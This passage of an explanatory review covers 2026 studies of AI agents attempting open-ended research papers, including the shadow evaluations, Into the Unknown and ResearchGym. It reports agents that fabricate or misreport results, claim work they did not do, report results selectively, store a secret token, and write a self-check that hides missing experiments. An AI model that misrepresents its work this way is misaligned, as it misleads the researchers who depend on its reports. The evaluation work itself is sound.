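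Kirgis and colleagues attribute the agents' failures to five causes: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to design flaws, failure to backtrack from dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift (gradually losing track of explicit instructions over a long run).

### What the agents did well

Both authors were impressed by the agents' literature searches, though the agents' papers had short reference lists. They thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of experiments over hundreds of GPU-hours, retrieved reviews by email and produced complete typeset papers. They solved every technical problem except one bug in OpenClaw, which the team patched.

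The team read the agents' code and the raw record of their model calls, and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. One agent made a security mistake by saving an access token in its code repository.

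Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was close to reward hacking. The criticism is fair with regard to effort, since a quick negative result lets an agent finish its paper without solving the problem. But neither agent deceived its AI referee, and both openly reported their repeated rejections.

### What the forecasters expected

The twelve collaborators who made predictions before the runs all work on AI research, evaluation or policy. They knew the details of the scaffold, but the survey did not include the research questions. One skipped the question about specific events during the runs, so some counts below are out of 11.

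| Prediction | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The authors would rate the paper at least "weak accept" | Median chance 30% | Neither paper came close |
| The agent would answer the question in a novel and defensible way, or impress the reviewer, without producing an acceptable paper | Median chance 60% | Some minor findings of interest, but no real answer |
| The agent would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 said yes | Both agents rejected ideas after small or artificial tests |
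| The agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve | 9 of 11 | Only the OpenClaw bug needed a person |
| The agent would report results selectively | 7 of 11 | The team found no misrepresentation |
| The agent would misreport or lie about an experiment | 4 of 11 | Subagents did, but the main agent caught them |
| The paper would have obvious formatting errors | 7 of 11 | Both papers were too long |

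The forecasters were much too pessimistic about the agents' engineering, but they were better at predicting why the agents would fail. Seven of the twelve named creativity and judgment as the likely cause.

Two rejections are too few to judge whether 30% was a good estimate. They are strong evidence against one respondent's estimate of 95%, because if that were right, two independent attempts would both fail only once in 400 times. The forecasts were also not fully independent of the results, since Africa and Voudouris took part in the survey and helped review the persona paper.

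The row on selective reporting is not clear-cut. Africa wrote that the persona results seemed to come from choices the agent made after seeing the data. An agent can make such choices without any deception, and someone reading the logs for dishonesty might not notice them.

### Were the graders fair?

The graders were not blind, and Africa's own solution had some influence on his review. In an aside that he said he would leave out of a real review, he complained that the agent had missed the point of his paper, which was partly to create a space that developers could search for new personas. An agent could answer the research question well without sharing that goal.

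But most of the criticisms don't depend on the human solutions. One is that a few failed signals don't prove a general impossibility. The AI referee, which saw only the agent's PDF, made the same point: "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". It also objected that the persona traits were hand-picked. Kirgis and colleagues found this kind of agreement on many of the main weaknesses.

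The AI reviewers gave more lenient verdicts. The referee mostly gave "weak reject", and the Stanford tool recommended accepting early drafts. Blind human reviewers might therefore have given higher scores than Africa and Nguyen did. But I doubt they would have accepted either paper, because the detector paper's evidence fell short of its main claim and the persona paper's results had no clear use.

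Doubts within the core team about runaway self-improvement are another possible source of bias. One member, Stephan Rabanser, also co-authored the human detector paper. But several of the team's choices favoured the agents, such as the longer deadline and the extra instructions to explore. Africa and Nguyen, who wrote the reviews, are not in the core team.

The team's views could have influenced the choice of questions and the explanation of the failures. The core team blames the failures on a lack of creativity and judgment, while some co-authors see faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", meaning the agents couldn't let go of an early conclusion. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team say they would like "adversarial collaborators" in the core team for future tests.

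### Was the scaffold to blame?

Eight of the twelve forecasters said a better scaffold might fix a failure, three said it would, and one said it wouldn't. A reader commented below the AI as Normal Technology post that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model, so the study measures the two together.

OpenClaw conflicted with the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, which crashed the session. The team's patch restarted the agent with a short summary of the error and a pointer to its project files, but each restart lost some of the agent's context. This happened five times in the persona run and 14 times in the detector run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, because the two papers were similar in quality and the agents failed in similar ways. The detector paper, which had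 more restarts, did score lower, but two runs are too few to tell whether the restarts contributed.

For a better test, the team repeated the detector experiment with a different model and scaffold. They used GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, both made by OpenAI, with the same time and token budgets. They chose the "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. If the agent stopped early, a loop ran another copy of the model to review the paper, passed the review back and restarted the work.

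This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It tried different hypotheses for most of those two days and began testing one at scale only after most of the money was gone. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. Again, the experiments were too small and the contribution was not new. The agent did improve on the first run in one respect, by finding and using a dataset with a real-world shift. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result.

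The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's bugs were the main cause, but it is weaker evidence than the first two runs. The team and an AI reviewer assessed this paper, and Kirgis and colleagues give no expert score for it. They also spent less time refining the Codex setup. A scaffold designed for research might still do better than either general-purpose scaffold.

But improving the scaffold may not be easy. After the pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, to revise the OpenClaw setup to keep the failures from recurring. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to solve the underlying problems. OpenClaw can support other kinds of long projects, since a similar setup with the older Opus 4.6 built and published the iPhone app.

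### Two questions and no human comparison

Counting the pilots and the rerun, the study includes five runs, all on the same two questions. The repeats show that the failures weren't peculiar to one run, but they can't show how agents would do on other research. Both questions came from empirical papers aimed at a top conference, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might do better on more incremental questions. The headline of Nature's August 2026 article, *AI isn't ready to research itself*, goes further than this evidence allows. So does the title of AI as Normal Technology's post, though the post calls the findings tentative.

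The study also had no human team working under the same limits. The human authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. Even a good research group might fail to write an acceptable paper in six days, and NeurIPS rejects most papers that human researchers submit. The agents had to submit a paper and could not instead report that they had nothing worth publishing.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that neither Opus agent used up its resources, and that the reviewers mostly criticized the choice of experiments rather than their number. They believe more time would have produced longer papers with the same central flaws. That is plausible for agents that gave up their main ideas on the first day and finished with more than half their money left. But the reply doesn't show how well skilled people would have done under the same limits. A human team might have produced a modest paper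 that Nguyen would have scored 3, or one as weak as the agent's, and those outcomes would support different conclusions about the gap between agents and researchers.

The team plans to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the researchers are seeking special access to test what that model can do.

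## Do other open-ended evaluations find the same failures?

The two rejected papers don't show whether agents would fail in the same way on other research. Several groups tested agents on more tasks in 2026, usually with an AI judge or a script in place of expert reviewers. This let them grade far more runs, but it made the grades easier to doubt. Agents did badly in these tests too, and as in the shadow evaluations, they often accepted weak evidence or gave up on a problem. The results differ most clearly on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in their agents' final papers, while *Into the Unknown* found that about half of its agents' papers claimed work the agents had not done.

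### Fifteen directions from laboratory scientists

*Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, uses 15 research directions from ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each direction follows up on one of the scientist's papers. As far as the scientist knew, nobody had published the follow-up, and it would merit publication if done well. The task specification gives agents the direction, although *Beyond fabrication* describes them as choosing it themselves. The specification also lists every condition the grader will check, so agents can't fail because of a hidden requirement.

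The directions vary in how much they leave the agent to decide. Some have a target, such as reducing the number of random samples that a method for training chemistry models needs. About half are exploratory questions, and the agent has to work out which experiment would answer them. One is how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and another is where a theory of plasma stops matching simulations.

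Most of the 15 original papers are not about AI research. Four are about quantum computing, only three are about machine learning for science, and the rest cover plasma physics, chemistry, materials, imaging and colour perception. An agent could therefore fail because it doesn't understand plasmas, which would be little evidence of how well it can study language models. Still, the work is closer to AI research than the topics are, because every experiment runs in code and several involve training a neural network.

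The agents had generous resources and no time limit. Six tasks came with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and the other nine with a 32-processor server. When an agent stopped, the evaluators relaunched it to review its own work, up to five times or until it judged the submission complete. Nine models each wrote one paper per direction, and nearly all of them ran in a scaffold from their own developer.

None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, which covered integrity, completeness and the scientist's conditions for success. None met every success condition, and only one, by GPT-6 Astra, included everything the task required. The table ranks the models by the share of task-specific conditions they met, counting both completeness and success conditions. The running times come from *Beyond fabrication*.

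| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Task-specific items passed | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% | 1.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% | 7.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% | 7.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% | 4.8 hours |
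| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% | 5.6 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% | 19.5 hours |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% | 13.9 hours |

The score of zero is partly due to the all-or-nothing rule. If a paper had to meet only 90% of the items in a check to pass it, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's papers would pass on integrity, eight on completeness and four on the success conditions, so at most four could pass all three checks. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each have three papers that meet 90% of the success conditions.

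Some of the missing items are also things that few journal reviewers would ask for, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments or a training log for every random seed. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. But the analysis or explanation was also inadequate in 104 submissions, and 83 missed a scientific target. The best current agents are close to meeting a detailed specification, but they still miss important parts of it.

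More time might not have helped. The slowest agents were among the weakest, and an agent's longer runs did not score better than its shorter ones. This is some evidence that the shadow evaluations did not fail for lack of time. It isn't conclusive, because the agents chose when to stop, and an agent may spend longer on a hard problem and still do worse than on an easy one.

### What the integrity check caught

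The integrity check covers problems that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever its results. The grader compares reported numbers with the logs, and checks whether the code does what the paper describes and whether the agent did the work it claims. It also looks for misreported baselines and for agents that used held-out test data during development. An item passes only if it passes in at least three of the four gradings.

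By this standard, 114 papers failed. Of these, 90 did not match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them.

Many of the errors behind these counts are less dramatic than the word "fabrication" suggests. *Beyond fabrication* gives examples from the judge's written reasons. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when the logs showed 320. Another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

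The same study examined where unsupported numbers came from. Its annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another gave 1.57 as the extra cost of a quantum circuit, but in the agent's files that number was a time in seconds. The remaining six results had no source in the files, although an agent may have taken some from the literature or calculated them without saving the result.

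Agents therefore seem to misplace real measurements much more often than they invent them. But the annotators left out whole numbers, because most of those are counts or years. This excludes the "ten seeds" claim and most claims about how many experiments an agent ran, so the 47 out of 53 figure doesn't measure how often agents claim experiments that never took place.

Another concern is that GPT-6 Astra both graded the papers and came first. To check for bias, *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions for integrity. Opus 5.5 passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models (those anyone can download) last. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

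A simple program that uses no language model also scored OpenAI's agents highest. It looks for each reported number in the agent's result files and checks whether the words around it describe the same result. On average, it confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other models. The program misses about two-thirds of the numbers that a person can trace, so unconfirmed numbers aren't necessarily wrong. It also processed only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers. Still, its results make it less likely that GPT-6 Astra won only because it judged its own work.

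Opus 5.5 is an odd case because it passed 90% of the official integrity items, but the program confirmed only 14% of its numbers. Only two or three of the official items per paper check whether numbers can be traced, so the official judge mostly looks at headline results. Opus 5.5 may report headline results correctly and other numbers carelessly.

Kim and colleagues also compared the judge's assessments with the scientists' comments from the blind reading of three follow-ups per original paper. The judge agreed with all 41 comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. It did worse on scientific quality and impact, where the rubric covered about 75% of the scientists' 73 criticisms and the judge agreed with 64% of those covered. The judge is therefore better at checking whether a paper meets stated conditions than at recognizing good science. The scientists read only papers by Opus 5,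 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this comparison can't confirm the judge's grades for the two newest models.

### Where in the research process agents fail

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures throughout the research process. A score for the finished paper doesn't show where the research went wrong. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. The agent receives a summary of earlier research and an unresolved problem, but not the paper's method or findings. It then works without human help through six stages: planning, literature search, experiments, analysis, writing and a review of its own report.

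Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, but none of the newest models tested in *Into the Unknown*.

Experts built a list of failures by reading complete runs, including code, data and logs, and noting what had gone wrong. They grouped these notes into 45 patterns, sorted by the stage where the failure appears and by its underlying cause. Three experts then labelled 50 runs independently and refined the definitions over five rounds. By the end, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

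An AI judge applied the list to all 800 runs. It could open the files and run the code, and it had to cite evidence for each failure, such as a log line or an exact number. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript. Access to the files probably helped, as it did for MLR-Judge. However, the experts tested the judge on the same 50 runs they had used to refine their definitions, so it might agree with experts less on new runs.

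The failures appeared in all six stages, and some spread from one stage to the next. An agent might carry an early error through to its conclusions or gradually drift from its original goal. Fei and colleagues trace most of the failure patterns to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning that agents don't reliably check their output against the evidence, revise what doesn't hold up, or question whether their approach was sound.

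Kim and colleagues reached a similar view when they read the logs of 64 submissions to *Into the Unknown*. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete or correct. In 34, it noticed a shortfall but wrote it up as a limitation or settled for a poor solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

In one case, Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings but left one setting out of its list of experiments. It then wrote a program that used the same list to check that every experiment had run. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four from the original plan were missing. The agent relied on this result in its later reviews.

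Fei and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the models, because the same patterns occur in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. Their evidence is weak, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI. The same patterns would also appear if all three scaffolds lacked a good way to make an agent check its work. The team acknowledges that it didn't test whether a better scaffold could fix the problem.

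### Why the two groups of tasks can't be compared

Of the 100 tasks, 70 are open-ended and 30 have an explicit target, such as a published record to beat. Fei and colleagues report the two groups separately but decline to compare them to see whether agents fail more often without a target, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

Papers with a clear target usually improve or correct a method, or extend one to new conditions, and all 30 tasks with targets come from papers like these. Papers that explain a mechanism, reconcile conflicting findings or overturn a consensus appear only in the open-ended group. The open-ended tasks cover all seven fields, while the tasks with targets are concentrated in fields where researchers have a number to compare. Some of the tasks with targets also come from older papers, which a model is more likely to have seen in training.

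If agents did worse on the open-ended group, the cause could be the lack of a target metric, the field, or the difficulty of explaining a mechanism. Evaluators could separate these causes by giving agents the same question twice, once with a metric and once without.

Whole projects are also difficult because an agent has to complete every step, as results from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) show. Its AstaBench benchmark tests agents on separate research skills and on complete projects, in which they turn an idea into working code and a report. In August 2025, the best agent often completed 60–70% of the steps in the hardest projects but completed every step in only 3% of those projects. An agent with a 70% chance of completing each of ten independent steps would have roughly the same success rate, because $0.7^{10}$ is about 0.03.

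By April 2026, agents had improved a lot on complete projects, but the gap between separate skills and complete projects remained. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 led on coding and data analysis but did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on complete projects. A Claude model grades these projects, which may favour Opus. AstaBench also gives the agent an idea to carry out, so a high score would not show that the agent can come up with a good idea.

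### What one good run shows

Agents also often fail when they have a score to improve. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took its five tasks from papers that won recognition at machine-learning and language conferences in 2025. The agent had to beat each paper's baselines without seeing the paper's own method, using one GPU for up to 24 hours. It could run the grading script at any time.

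An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. It beat the baselines in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. Each task has several parts, such as testing the method on different datasets, and the agent produced valid results for an average of 26.5% of these parts. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had similar problems.

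But the one successful run also beat the published solution. The task was to explain the predictions of time-series models, and the human paper had earned a spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. So GPT-5 could sometimes produce a better method than experts had published, but not reliably.

If an agent has a chance $p$ of succeeding in each run, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent runs is

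$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1/15$, ten runs would give the agent about an even chance of at least one success. That estimate is very uncertain, because one success in 15 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The success rate probably also varies between tasks. The agent may be fairly good at the time-series problem and have almost no chance on the other four.

The gap between an agent's best and typical runs matters less when a script can grade the results. A company could run an agent 50 times on a ResearchGym task and keep the best method. On an open-ended task like the detector question, an expert would have to review 50 papers to find a good one, and each review takes days.

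Agents in ResearchGym could check their score at any time, but they still had some of the same failures as agents in the shadow evaluations. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that they were impatient, managed time and resources poorly, and placed too much confidence in weak ideas. The lack of a score therefore can't be the only cause of these failures. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may have fewer of these problems.

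The AI Village, a project by the organisation AI Digest, is at the other extreme, with a goal that no script could score. Models from several companies share chat rooms and pursue a common goal. In May 2026, AI Digest (2026) told the agents to fine-tune a model to lead one of the rooms. They had to decide what a good leader would be like and train a model to match.

The agents did produce a leader, after about three days, two changes of base model and more than ten saved versions, according to AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader*, a profile with an AI-written summary that may contain errors. The leader, a version of the Kimi model, first got stuck in a loop of confusion about itself. *AIs finetune their own leader* argues that the training probably didn't cause this, because the ordinary Kimi in the Village showed mild signs of the same problem. The leader then chose a project, a dashboard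 of statistics about the Village, and the other agents spent 20 hours building it.

This is evidence that agents can complete the engineering for a fine-tuning project, but hardly evidence that they can do good research, because a working leader may be no better than the model the agents started with. To find out, someone would have to give the original Kimi the same job and compare the two.

### Why did the shadow evaluations find no fabrication?

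Different definitions of misconduct explain a lot of the disagreement. Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to mislead, while the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* also catches honest mistakes, such as a description that no longer matches the code. The detector paper might well have failed that check, since Viet Nguyen found that the main text and an appendix described different procedures, and the code can't match both.

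Neither definition covers everything that makes a paper misleading. *Beyond fabrication* describes a problem that can arise without any invented numbers. In InnovationEval, an October 2026 test by the research organisation Epoch AI, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, but barely mentioned this selection or didn't mention it at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

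But a stricter definition can't explain everything. Most reviewers would worry about the 68 papers that presented unfinished work as finished, even if some of the claims were only slightly wrong.

The choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the same model got very different verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both of the original shadow papers, but all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check, including nine that claimed work it hadn't done. Models do differ a lot, though, as GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes show.

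Chance could explain some of this. If Opus 4.8 makes a false claim about completed work in 60% of its papers, two independent papers would both be free of such claims 16% of the time. Two papers without false claims are therefore weak evidence that the shadow evaluations had solved the problem.

The way the agents checked their work may also have helped. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent caught its subagents' false results, and errors may be easier to notice in a subagent's report than in one's own work. The main agent also had a separate AI referee. *Into the Unknown* instead had the relaunched agent decide whether its own submission was complete. *Beyond fabrication* reports that the software running this check failed more often for some of the Claude-based agents, so their poor results may partly reflect the scaffold.

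The tasks may have created different temptations. The shadow evaluations let the agent choose its experiments, so it could drop one and write about the others. *Into the Unknown* requires many specific experiments and records, so an agent that skips some has to either admit that its submission is incomplete or describe work it didn't do.

The difference in definitions is probably the largest factor, but its effect can't be separated from those of checking and task design using the published results. Grading the two shadow papers with the *Into the Unknown* integrity check would show how much depends on the definition. Evaluators could then rerun Opus 4.8 on the laboratory scientists' tasks with a separate agent checking every claim, to see whether this removes the false ones.

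## Why do agents fail when no score tells them they are getting closer?

Without a score, the agents in the shadow evaluations could not improve their research by hill-climbing. But this alone doesn't explain why they settled on an approach within hours or submitted weak papers with more than half of their token budget unused. AI as Normal Technology reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. The logs are detailed enough to separate five kinds of failure, but they contain much less evidence about the causes, and the people who read them disagree about what those causes are.

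### Dropping ideas after small tests

The persona agent set aside 42 hours for open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The detector agent kept exploring into the second day, but it had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It committed to its main negative claim 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgment about what makes research publishable. Both agents tested their ideas on small datasets they picked or generated themselves. The detector agent used real tables but created the shifts in them artificially. It used data with real-world shifts only at the end, to support a conclusion it had already reached.

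An illustrative example, with numbers that don't come from either run, shows how small tests can mislead. Suppose an agent compares a new method with an old one on 20 cases each. The new method really is better, by 0.3 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much results vary from case to case). The agent uses the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. Its chance of detecting the improvement, called the power of the test, is roughly

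$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(d\sqrt{n/2} - 1.96\right),$$

where $d$ is the true effect in standard deviations, $n$ is the number of cases per group, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$. With $d = 0.3$ and $n = 20$, the power is only about 15%. To raise it to 80%, the agent would need about 175 cases per group, nearly nine times as many.

Suppose the agent has three ideas that are all this good and gives each one the small test. It will miss each one 85% of the time, so it will drop all three about 61% of the time ($0.85^3 \approx 0.61$).

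A failed small test should hardly change the agent's mind. Say it starts out thinking that an idea has a 50% chance of working. A good idea fails the test 85% of the time and a useless one 95% of the time, so after a failure the chance that the idea works is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 47\%.$$

If the idea had failed the test with 175 cases per group, the chance would fall to about 17%, which might be a good reason to move on.

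The order in which agents test their hypotheses makes this worse. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents always started with their most ambitious hypothesis. An agent that does this and relies on weak tests will probably discard its boldest ideas first and end up with its weakest. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones. The agent can then easily fall back on a negative result, since every failed test seems to support it.

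An agent can also reject a good idea because it set the threshold for success too high. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six recent models seven new papers on language processing and asked each model to propose small follow-up experiments, setting a threshold for each in advance. On one paper, four of the agents and agent teams chose to test whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points, and their results met it. The fourth required 8 points and its result fell short, though the AI reviewers thought it also supported the hypothesis. An agent that treated a missed threshold as a refutation would have dropped a hypothesis that its own data supported.

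Premature rejection only partly fits the detector run. Viet Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so its small tests may have given the right answer. The agent's mistake was to treat a handful of failures as proof that nothing else could work. The persona run is a clearer case of premature rejection. The agent never tested two of its three planned methods, and Africa thought it failed to produce harmful behaviour largely because its training texts were poor. Kirgis and colleagues don't report rerunning the discarded ideas on a larger scale, so we don't know how many good ones the agents rejected.

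### Answering criticism with caveats

The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were not good enough. Their own AI referee never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision across the two runs. When it objected that a claim was unsound, the agents usually narrowed the claim and added qualifications until they could call the paper honest.

That can be the right response to a single objection, but an agent that does it every round ends up with a claim that is hard to dispute and not worth publishing. This may explain why the human reviewers praised the detector paper's honesty about its limitations but complained that the persona paper's hedging hid what the agent had done.

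The AI reviews contained many of the criticisms that the experts later made. Africa worried that counting typical words was a circular way to measure a trait. In its final self-review, the agent had already asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity rather than topic, and had pointed out that one would hardly expect a model trained on a harmless tone to turn harmful. In the detector run's self-review, the agent objected that it had compared its method with its own reimplementations of earlier detectors instead of the released code, and Nguyen later made the same objection. Some forecasters had predicted that the self-reviews would get lost in details and fail to judge novelty, but in this one the agent did judge it, writing that the paper largely confirmed what people already believed.

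The human reviews differed from the AI reviews mainly in their priorities. Nguyen, for example, asked for experiments on more real datasets but said they wouldn't raise his score unless the paper introduced a genuinely new detection method. The AI reviews listed fatal flaws next to many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. An agent can fix most of the flaws on such a list without making the paper publishable.

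Both agents also put too much weight on favourable reviews when other reviewers raised problems. The Stanford tool recommended accepting early drafts, while other reviewers objected that the text read like a converted internal document and that some results depended on a single case. Both agents cited the Stanford tool's recommendation in their final reports.

Even the stricter referee may have been too generous. It mostly gave a "weak reject", which suggests that a paper is close to acceptance and gives an agent good reason to revise it instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher and more accurate grades might have led the agents to change their approach.

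The agents needed new ideas, not just more revision. They could have reframed the question, redesigned a weak experiment or found a stronger test of the same hypothesis. Nguyen and colleagues had such an idea when they decided to retrain part of the PFN. The agents responded to criticism with new experiments, some of them demanding, but these mostly tested claims they had already made.

### Judging research and producing it

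Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. The same is true of people in many fields. For example, a reader can often follow a proof that they could never have found. If models have this gap, developers could train an agent by having it write many papers and learn from the grades a reviewing model gives them.

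But this works only if the reviewing model can tell good papers from bad ones. The shadow evaluations can't show whether it can, because they included no good papers. Evaluators could give the same model the human authors' papers in the same format and see whether it scores them higher.

The overlap with the experts' criticisms is some evidence that the AI reviewers can tell which flaws matter. The evidence would be stronger if the AI reviews had been short, since a long list of objections is likely to include the important ones by chance. The Stanford tool recommended accepting some drafts, but these were early versions of papers that the experts rejected.

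Training agents against a reviewer whose objections have little to do with quality would teach them to avoid those objections without doing better research. A reviewer that approves too easily would be just as unhelpful. Kanke cites work which found that models judging the soundness of research proposals are strongly biased towards approval.

Kanke's own experiment suggests that models can be better at producing ideas than at choosing between them. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team. It proposed five experiments per paper, predicted whether each would pass its threshold, and ranked them. Another model then tried to carry out every experiment, whatever its rank. Three models reviewed the results and judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. For the four larger models, the share was about three in five.

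The rankings were much less impressive. An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents had read the literature and, in some cases, the code, but their predictions of what would happen were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals.

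The two studies test different kinds of judgment, so their findings are compatible. Models may be able to find flaws in a finished paper and still be bad at judging which experiment is worth running. An agent needs the second ability at the start of a project. Kanke's evidence is limited because all three judges were language models, and two of them were also being tested. The experiments were also small, using at most 45 minutes on one GPU.

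### Never starting again

A researcher without a new idea can still recognize that an approach is failing, throw the work away and go back to exploring. The two agents did this only on a small scale, by rerunning experiments, adding checks and withdrawing claims. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that.

The detector agent instead changed its goal with more than 100 hours left. It had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the change, but it didn't have to decide on the first day.

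The scaffold let the agents start over by giving the original question to a new subagent with no record of the failed approaches. The agents routinely used subagents for other work, but rarely for this.

The persona agent did try a new method at the end, after the team had extended its deadline. If it had done so on the second day, it would have had time to learn from the failure and try again.

### Unspent budgets and forgotten rules

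Both agents had instructions to use whatever time, money and computing power they had left. They often checked how much remained but didn't change their plans in response. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again.

The logs also contain several cases of instruction drift. Both papers exceeded the length limits for the text and abstract. Only one agent used its refine.ink review, although refine.ink was the best reviewing tool. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in their runs but later ignored them.

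The rule on exploration allowed an exception if a subagent approved, so an early start could reflect either the subagent's bad judgment or a forgotten rule. The page limit is a clearer case because it had no such exception. An agent can also count pages with a single command, so the lack of a measure can't explain why both papers were too long.

### Six explanations and their predictions

The collaborators on the study offered several names for what went wrong, including a lack of creativity, "epistemic lock-in", short-sightedness and functional fixedness (seeing only the usual way to use something). Kirgis and colleagues settled on "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required, whereas the other terms describe possible mechanisms. The main explanations make different predictions:

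| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Developers train models mainly on tasks with checkable answers | Agents struggle with unfamiliar tasks even when there is a score; training them to choose between directions helps |
| Models lack creativity | A fresh copy with the same question comes up with the same few ideas |
| Agents become fixated on an early framing | A fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier work finds a better approach |
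| Agents lose information when the scaffold compresses a long history | Keeping more of the history, or repeating the instructions, prevents many failures |
| The scaffold is weak | The same model does much better in another scaffold |
| Agents don't know how much they can do in an hour | Agents misjudge their budgets in both directions; accurate estimates of their speed help |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For instance, training on checkable tasks could make agents fixate if it rewards them for committing quickly to a solution.

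### A board game that agents failed to learn

Kirgis and colleagues cite a board-game experiment as a parallel to their findings. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorized it, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision is unlikely to be the main problem.

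The agents played the opening part of the game up to 30 times. They had the rules, a map and a database of cards, and they could keep notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, and the rest were practice. The score was the number of objectives completed, out of 21. An experienced human completed 20. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored far below that, and none improved over the 30 games.

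One reason was poor tactics. In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and can play for about 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 per round, which allows about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged 2.1, which allows nearly eight. They kept making the same mistakes.

The agents also explored very little. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Epoch AI sorted the possible decks into 32 broad types. Each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8, the model in both original shadow evaluations, tried only about a quarter as many decks as some older models.

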